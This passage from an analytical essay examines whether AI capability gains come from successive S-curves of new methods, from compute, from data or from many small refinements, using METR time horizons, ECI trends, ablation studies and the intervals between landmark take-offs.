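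A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For time horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

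The pair of straight lines performed best across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. The line for reasoning models started higher than the other and rose two to three times as fast. This is the clearest sign of a separate curve in the overall record, and it appears when the history of methods suggests it should.

But Epoch AI could not rule out a smoother acceleration. When it repeated each comparison after removing individual models or short stretches of data, several gradually accelerating curves still fit almost as well as the best one. The division into reasoning and other models was also imprecise, because laboratories began using more test-time compute and more reinforcement learning over the same few months.

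WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and laboratories have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that setting. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a real break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

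The study is better evidence for a break than for an S-curve. None of the eight formulas levels off towards a ceiling. The two straight lines could have shown slower progress from a second method, but not a method's progress levelling off. The line for non-reasoning models kept rising, at a third to a half the pace of the other line. Pretraining and human feedback share that line, so the study did not test whether they followed separate curves.

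### What a product of S-curves looks like

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits curves with ceilings to METR's older estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. A single logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by this fit the fastest progress was already over.

They also proposed a model with two components, in which the time horizon h depends on the release date d:

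h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is a logistic curve for base models, and r is a logistic curve for reasoning, which applies only to reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. The components multiply because reasoning improves a good base model but is useless without one. In the fit, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

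To show how such a series behaves, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version. Take k logistic curves with ceilings of 1 and inflection points at times α, 2α, 3α and so on, where α is at least 2, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x - α) · σ(x - 2α) · … · σ(x - kα)

The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(-x)). Long before its inflection point, each factor is almost exactly an exponential with rate 1. Multiplying exponentials adds their rates, so at first the product grows like e^(kx). Long after its inflection point, a factor is almost 1 and adds almost nothing to the growth. By the theorem, f stays within a factor of five of an exponential with rate k up to time 0, and is at least a quarter of its ceiling from the last inflection point onwards.

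Calculus gives the growth rate at every moment. The derivative of ln σ(x - iα) is 1 - σ(x - iα), so the growth rate of the product is the sum of these terms. Each one falls from 1 to 0 and equals one half at its curve's inflection point. With three curves and α = 4, the contributions are:

| Time | Curve with inflection at 4 | Curve with inflection at 8 | Curve with inflection at 12 | Growth rate of the product |
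|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The growth rate is roughly the number of curves that have not yet passed their inflection points. With a fixed set of curves, it can only fall. It stays constant if a new curve joins each time an old one passes its inflection point. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore consist entirely of S-curves, as long as new methods kept arriving at that rate. Ge and colleagues read METR's exponential forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue.

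The simplified product cannot explain an acceleration, however, because every future method contributes its full growth rate from the beginning. Reasoning, for example, would already have been multiplying progress in 2019. The "1 +" in the fitted model avoids this. If r grows at an initial rate of 1, reasoning adds γ₂r(1 - r) / (1 + γ₂r) to the growth rate. With γ₂ = 20, the addition is 0.02 when r is 0.001, rises to 0.64 when r is 0.2, and falls back to 0.05 when r is 0.95. A new S-curve of this kind therefore brings a burst of faster growth and then a slowdown. The break Epoch AI found matches the burst, but the slowdown has not appeared so far.

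### How the fits did on later models

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error in the time horizon, not its logarithm. The single logistic curve scored 27, the two-component model 204 and METR's exponential 340. The square roots are about 5, 14 and 18, evidently in minutes. An error of 18 minutes is about a tenth of the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but more than three times that of the original GPT-4, so a handful of models from 2025 largely determined the ranking. METR's exponential was also at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to the logarithms. The comparison used the same models that the curves had been fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledged these problems and presented plateauing as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

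Later models provide a fairer test. On METR's older scale, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the single curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes on 6 June. Its ceiling is twice that, or about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded this ceiling before the preprint appeared. METR added it to the chart in December 2025 with a time horizon of 289 minutes on the older scale, but this was weak evidence on its own because the 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had changed its tasks by then, which had lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would still put it only a little above five hours, near the bottom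 of the interval for Opus 4.6.

The two-component model lasted longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The forecast had reasoning at half its maximum contribution by then and base models well past their inflection point, so the final ceiling should be no more than about double the time horizon at that point. The last AI model in the data had a time horizon of just under three hours. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that becomes about six hours by June 2026, which implies a ceiling of roughly 12 hours at most. Opus 4.6 had reached that level four months earlier. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

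The long-run exponential was also too slow. In January 2026, Cotra, who joined METR early that year, started from a time horizon of five hours for Opus 4.5 and extended the 2019–2025 trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to the 24-hour forecast.

In November 2026, about five months after reasoning's supposed inflection point, METR published results on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The fitted forecast of a plateau in mid-2026 was therefore wrong, at least for tasks that a program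 can check. The same fit also described base models poorly, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, more than a year after base models were supposed to have started slowing down.

None of this disproves the idea behind the model, because anyone can refit the model with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, and it will again match past data. METR does not fit a logistic curve to the trend, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

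### Bends that come from the tasks

Before looking for S-curves in METR's chart, one has to know which of its bends would survive a different set of tasks. Changing the tasks in January 2026 left the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the more recent ones:

| Period | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
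| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress speeds up in both columns, so the acceleration does not depend on the newer tasks, though its size does. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the figures for the whole period use the same first three data points in both columns.

The older chart already showed a gradual change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A sudden new method would probably have caused a sharper bend, although a few models a year are not enough to date one precisely.

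The newer tasks also show an apparent plateau. GPT-4's first version, from March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, the version from that November has one of 3.6, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only five or six. On the older tasks, the two versions of GPT-4 scored 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, a gain of more than half in eight months, and GPT-4o scored 9.2. The pause therefore falls in 2023 on the newer tasks and in the following winter and spring on the older ones. The uncertainty is larger than any of these differences, since the interval for the November version runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. This makes the plateau weak evidence that pretraining slowed down before reasoning took over.

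Another reason to distrust this part of the chart is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. They found that each doubling added roughly the same difficulty over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes was not much harder for the models than one that takes three.

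Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability can carry a model across the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian compared a model with a four-minute time horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. The two models' chances of success differed less, at every task length, than those of models separated by a similar multiple elsewhere on the scale. The researchers' estimates also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, mostly because they did better for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

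The acceleration of 2024 probably didn't come from models passing quickly through the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the published time horizons. By forcing a straight line through the flat region, METR had in effect plotted ability and labelled it in minutes. The labels are unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes, but the shape of the curve is a reasonable guide to ability throughout.

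The same reassurance may not extend to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the roughly 30 hours that the older tasks covered. If difficulty flattened out again, time horizons would shoot up without much gain in ability, and if it steepened, they would stall while models kept improving. METR's ability to measure this is limited because people had completed timed runs of only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more.

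Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the length of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty of averages based on a few people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failures lengthened the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

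Because the chart's scale is logarithmic, correcting human times that are all too short by the same factor would move every point up by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them unusually fast. METR would then have recorded the long tasks as too short, and true progress would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

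The kind of task may matter more than any of these corrections. METR's November set included work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' new evaluations for AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by the models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison relies on converting ECI scores into time horizons, which METR did not measure for these models. But the comparison is a good reason to treat the steep reasoning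 line as a record of checkable tasks and not of AI's abilities in general.

### Acceleration without a new method

Progress could also speed up because laboratories put more effort into their existing methods. In November 2026, METR found that this was probably happening at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, and its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Capabilities advanced about twice as fast after October 2025 as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

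METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", to AI systems that do research and engineering work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The acceleration may have begun for a mixture of reasons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's estimate of AI's share applies to the persistence of the faster pace, not to its start.

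Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much extra research such a doubling would need. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If efficiency used to contribute as much growth as compute, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before to double the combined rate. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra used a range of two to three.

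Finding more efficient algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experimental compute does not speed up, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times as much because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

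A doubled pace of progress looks like the steep part of a new S-curve when plotted against time, but it looks like a slowdown when plotted against research labour, because roughly ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. The tenfold estimate is very uncertain and leaves out compute, but even if labour had only quadrupled, progress per unit of labour would have halved.

A new method makes each unit of effort more productive, whereas AI assistance adds more effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same distinction and thinks both contributed to the recent acceleration. Davidson thinks reinforcement learning caused some of it by making progress easier. The less of the acceleration one attributes to AI labour, the more one has to attribute to easier progress.

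Public data are not enough to determine the proportions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, which would look more like a single advance, perhaps in pretraining, than a lasting acceleration. When the company's unreleased models are included, the data show a faster trend instead of a jump. METR saw more, including data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain how to put it together.

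## Whether new methods, scale or new data produced the gains

The record of overall progress can show when the pace changed, but not why. The S-curve account rests on the assumption that new methods caused the changes. But the five methods could also have been successive ways to use more compute or data, which would make them less distinct than they seem from their separate names. To compare these explanations, researchers need to measure the benefits of better methods and more compute in the same unit.

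### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain measures a new method's improvement as the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's result. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, its gain is 2.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. According to its scaling curve, the 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the gain from the 2026 method is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. At only 10²⁵ operations, the 2026 method gives a result that the 2025 method can match with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain is only 2.5.

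The two answers differ because some innovations help more at larger scale. Suppose that the distance to the loss floor falls as C^(-0.06) with an old method and as C^(-0.09) with a new one, where C is compute in units of the amount at which they do equally well. The new method then needs only C^(2/3) to match the old one, and its gain is C^(1/3):

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
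|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

Nobody invents anything between the first row and the last. But someone who compared each year's best model with the old method would see efficiency rise every year, and could easily mistake growth in compute for a series of inventions.

### The record from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected the results of 231 language models on standard test texts and fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which each weight and each training token counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

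One rough calculation found that better methods from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Because the two gains multiply, we can compare their logarithms, and compute accounts for 58% of the total. A second calculation added the factors in every possible order and averaged each one's contribution to the fall in loss. By that measure, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the fall.

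The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain is uncertain. Nine years of halvings at 8.4 months each give a gain of only about 7,400-fold, and no models in the data directly showed a gain as large as 22,000-fold. The fit also assumes that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The fit also counts better training data as better methods, because it cannot separate the two.

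Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The pace of improvement didn't clearly fall afterwards, so in this analysis the transformer looks like one large step among many. But their formula treats the transformer as a fixed 4.6% reduction in loss, so it can barely represent a gain that grows with scale.

### Taking the methods apart

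Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead. They began with ablations, which test how much one part of a system matters by removing or replacing it. In a small transformer, they changed one component at a time, such as the activation function, the method of marking word positions, or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by a factor of less than 2, and the common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM, multiplied to 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9.

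They then trained LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 20 million weights, and transformers up to about 29 million. Undoing four improvements that came after 2017 made the transformer less efficient but hardly changed how fast its loss fell as compute increased. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. One plausible reason is that transformers keep improving as they are given more of the earlier text, well past the amount at which LSTMs stop improving.

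The other gain that grew with scale came from the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. It saved little compute for small models but more and more for larger ones.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains over an LSTM were:

| Change | Gain | Share of total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
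| Better balance of weights and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

By this estimate, two innovations account for 88% of the progress, and most of their value appeared only as compute grew. The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The series' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress over time.

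The figure of 352 depends on extending the LSTM's curve to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used for any LSTM. The two innovations still made up most of the total when the researchers made the difference in slopes 25% larger or smaller, but more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs at larger scale. The comparison is also between a plain LSTM and a transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adding attention and how much from dropping recurrence. The strong results of RNMT+, a recurrent translation network with attention, suggest that much of the benefit came from attention.

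### Faster progress since 2023

More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks on one scale and put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year from the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

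The MIRI figure is a rate of catching up to existing performance, which is easier than reaching it first. A small model can learn from a larger one's outputs, as DistilBERT did from BERT's. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute, but it needed an already trained BERT to learn from.

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, now at Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that outside estimates had been far higher.

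Kaplan's claim and the finding that compute contributed most of the gains can both be true, because Ho's team studied pretraining loss up to 2023, whereas Kaplan was writing about the capabilities of finished models, which also depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan was also arguing that training compute is a poor basis for regulation. Each factor's share of the gains can't be calculated from only an upper limit on most models' compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), this is because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it.

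### A few distinct methods

If a few distinct methods produced most of the gains, the transformer is the best early example and reasoning the best recent one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

GPT-4o and o3 differ greatly in capability despite nearly equal pretraining losses, which strengthens the case for reasoning training. In Kaplan's figures, as Faisal reports them, o1 had almost the same loss as those two models and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, between their scores. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876 against about 0.90, but scored only 137. Better text prediction therefore did not substitute for the new training, at least at the scale OpenAI had reached. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses to one another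 but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The objection to crediting a new method for the gains in reasoning is that reasoning models use more compute outside pretraining. They write much longer answers, and laboratories soon spent heavily on reinforcement learning. Compute explains the gains from human feedback less well, since most of them came at once. Convolution looks less essential in hindsight, because vision transformers later did about as well without it.

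### One long climb driven by compute

Deep learning's progress can also be read as one long rise, with each method a new way to turn compute into performance. GPUs made large convolutional networks practical, transformers could train on many words in parallel, and reasoning made it worthwhile to spend compute on producing answers. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit this reading, because the transformer's advantage would have stayed small if compute had not grown.

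The pace of progress once fitted the view that scale produced the gains. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, cites research by Whitfill and colleagues which found that training compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. But time horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, with no matching acceleration in compute. The post concludes that companies can find methods, such as reinforcement learning, that add a lot of capability for a small part of the training budget.

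A defender of the compute reading can answer that the final training run is the wrong place to look. Laboratories also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both labour and research compute multiplies it by 2. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Allowing for that increase cuts the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI labour from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

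But this defence changes the claim. If compute helps by letting researchers find better methods, those methods are still what improve the models. Compute would then help explain where new S-curves come from, but they would still be separate curves.

### New data for old ideas

Jack Morris argued in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) that all four big breakthroughs happened because researchers gained access to a new source of data: labelled images, text from the web, human judgements of answers, and programs that check answers. Most of the underlying ideas were already old, as convolution was by 2012. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an earlier essay in Edge, suggested that building good datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

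In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, to test the importance of data. They trained small models on the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different texts are not comparable. With 10¹⁹ operations, the gain from the oldest to the newest data was 12.0, and the gain from the oldest to the newest recipe was 3.7.

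Together, the newest data and recipe multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or by about 15 over the six years. That is far less than 44, the product of their separate gains, and not much more than the gain from data alone. As in the ablations, the gains partly overlap.

The experiment starts with GPT-2, so it includes no change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. It is therefore compatible with the result from Gundlach and colleagues, who changed the network and kept the data fixed. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more from carefully filtered data, since they have little capacity to waste. They also think newer recipes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment can't measure.

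The result also does not directly support Morris's claim, which is about opening new sources. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same web crawl, so the gains came from choosing better text within one source.

The post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents researcher Beren Millidge's broader case for data quality. Millidge points out that laboratories have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text, and that they spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI considers this a better explanation for the most recent gains than the growing advantage of transformers, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It doubts that data explains everything, since some estimates meant to exclude models trained on synthetic data still show very fast progress.

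The 2012 ImageNet contest is the clearest evidence that data alone did not produce the gains. The runner-up had the same 1.2 million training photographs as AlexNet but made 60% more errors. ImageNet made AlexNet's success possible, but a team also needed a method that could learn from the data.

### Many small improvements

Steady refinement may have produced most of the gains, with no single breakthrough mattering much. Image recognition offers some support for this, since the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019 while researchers kept the basic convolutional network and improved it piece by piece. The steady halving of required compute in Ho and colleagues' language-model data looks similar.

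The ablations are the strongest evidence that refinements did not produce most of the gains. If they had, undoing the transformer's later improvements should have hurt performance far more than it did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws heavily on the same study, also distinguishes the transformer and the 2022 correction from ordinary adjustments.

But the ablations cover only some of the published changes, and only in tiny models. They leave out changes that save time or memory without reducing the number of operations, and they capture little of the benefit of changes that stop large runs from failing. Gundlach and colleagues' total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain. Many untested refinements could account for the difference, but so could better data.

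### Where the predictions differ

Each reading makes at least one prediction that the others do not:

| Reading | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct methods | Each laboratory speeds up when it adopts a new method | Fits OpenAI in 2024, disputed for Anthropic in 2025 |
| Compute | The largest training runs produce the best models | Contradicted by GPT-4.5 and some Claude models of 2026 |
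| New data | Different designs do about equally well on the same data | True of recent image networks, false of LSTMs and of the 2012 contest |
| Small improvements | Modest gains multiply into a very large one | False in small experiments, untested at the frontier |

The timing of each laboratory's acceleration is an especially useful test of what produced the gains, because compute and public data grew for the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for other models. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* broke this down by company. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The pace of the whole frontier did not double twice. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both companies got the same benefit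 from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times.

If so, METR gave AI labour too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if its reinforcement learning took months more to reach a large enough scale. Better pretraining could also explain the acceleration. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. The difference in timing is good evidence that something specific to each laboratory mattered, but it does not show what that was.

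If new data produced the gains, progress should also slow when a source of data runs out, but nobody has yet been able to test this properly. According to the post on Millidge's argument, data is likely to run out between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses fell quickly in 2026 even though the stock of human text had not suddenly grown. Synthetic data may be part of the reason, but Patel and Han did not test it, and they consider whether it can replace new text a crucial open question.

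## How long the gaps were, and whether the cycles are getting shorter

The dates of the five curves show how long the field waited for each new method. The gaps below are in calendar months, and a negative gap means that two curves overlapped.

| Curve | Precursor | Take-off | Saturation signal | Successor's take-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | about 1990 | Oct 2012 | Dec 2015, on ImageNet | Aug 2015 | -4 |
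| Attention in translation | Sept 2014 | Aug 2015 | June 2017, English-German only | Oct 2018 | 16 at most |
| Pretraining | Nov 2015 | Oct 2018 | none | Mar 2022 | overlap, 57 months so far |
| Human feedback | June 2017 | Mar 2022 | May 2023 to Dec 2024 | Sept 2024 | 16 to -3 |
| Reasoning | Jan 2022 | Sept 2024 | none | none agreed | |

Only the overlap between pretraining and human feedback is certain. Even if pretraining saturated in March 2023, as many people later believed, InstructGPT had already come out a year earlier. The 16-month gap after the transformer would be only two months if the translation curve ended with the back-translation results of August 2018. The gap before o1 depends on which of the two studies we take as showing that human feedback had saturated, and pretraining had not saturated in either case.

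The four-month overlap between convolutional networks and attention is weak evidence that the cycles are getting shorter, because the two methods belonged to different fields. In image recognition, the next method was the vision transformer, which appeared in October 2020, nearly five years after ResNet. Convolutional networks kept improving during those years, but a list of famous methods from different fields can hide such a long gap within one field.

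### The eighteen months after GPT-4

The clearest candidate for a real gap is the period between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in that time, human feedback was yielding smaller gains, and nobody had released a reasoning model. Time horizons on METR's newer tasks also barely grew during 2023. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, according to The Decoder. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

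A model can hold a long lead because the field slowed down or because the model started ahead of the trend. Suppose the best score normally rises by eight points a year and one company releases a model eight points above the trend. The record then stays flat for a year, even if every other company improves at its usual pace. The Decoder describes GPT-4 as a real outlier when it came out, so at least part of the flat stretch that followed was probably rivals catching up.

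The ECI also started rising faster before o1 appeared. Epoch AI found that a change of slope in April 2024 best fitted the data. After that date, the best score rose about 15 points a year, up from about 8, an increase of 90%. The same kind of analysis found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Neither date is precise because there are so few leading models each year, and Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

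If the April date is right, the slow period lasted 13 months at most, and models without reasoning training ended it. o1 still brought a jump, as its smaller version, o1-mini, scored about 137 on the ECI, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about ten months. The evidence supports a pause of roughly a year at the frontier and a longer one for OpenAI's base models, but not an 18-month pause across the whole field.

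### Intervals between take-offs

People who say that the cycles are getting shorter usually have a list of landmarks in mind: AlexNet in October 2012, the transformer in June 2017, GPT-3 in May 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024. The intervals between them do shorten at every step. They do not if we use the take-off dates from the first table, or the precursors:

| Interval, in months | Famous landmarks | Take-offs | Precursors |
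|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 56 | 34 | about 290 |
| Second to third | 35 | 38 | 14 |
| Third to fourth | 30 | 41 | 19 |
| Fourth to fifth | 22 | 30 | 55 |
| Fifth to December 2026 | 27 | 27 | 59 |

The first two columns both start with AlexNet and end with o1, so they differ only in the three dates between. The options are the attention networks of August 2015 or the transformer for the second curve, BERT or GPT-3 for the third, and InstructGPT or ChatGPT for the fourth. Of the eight possible combinations, only the famous landmarks (the transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT) give intervals that shorten every time. Replacing ChatGPT with InstructGPT, which used much the same method eight months earlier, breaks the pattern.

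The gaps between landmarks also could not keep shrinking at the same rate. On average, each gap is 0.73 times as long as the one before. At that rate, the next take-off was due in January 2026, and infinitely many more would follow before the end of 2029.

If the curves are dated from their precursors, the intervals between them grow longer after the second curve. The order of the curves also becomes uncertain, because human feedback's precursor could be older than pretraining's if simpler systems that came before Christiano and colleagues' work are counted. The time from precursor to take-off shows no steady trend either. It was 22 years for convolution, 11 months for attention, 35 months for pretraining, 57 months for human feedback and 32 months for reasoning.

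By December 2026, 27 months had passed since o1, longer than the 22 months between ChatGPT and o1 but shorter than the 30 between InstructGPT and o1. The missing sixth take-off is only weak evidence that the cycles have stopped shortening, because observers often recognise a take-off late, as Karpathy did with reasoning models. A sixth curve may already have begun, and there are three main candidates.

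### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Laboratories can run several agents as a team that shares its findings. The number of agents would then be the new thing to scale.

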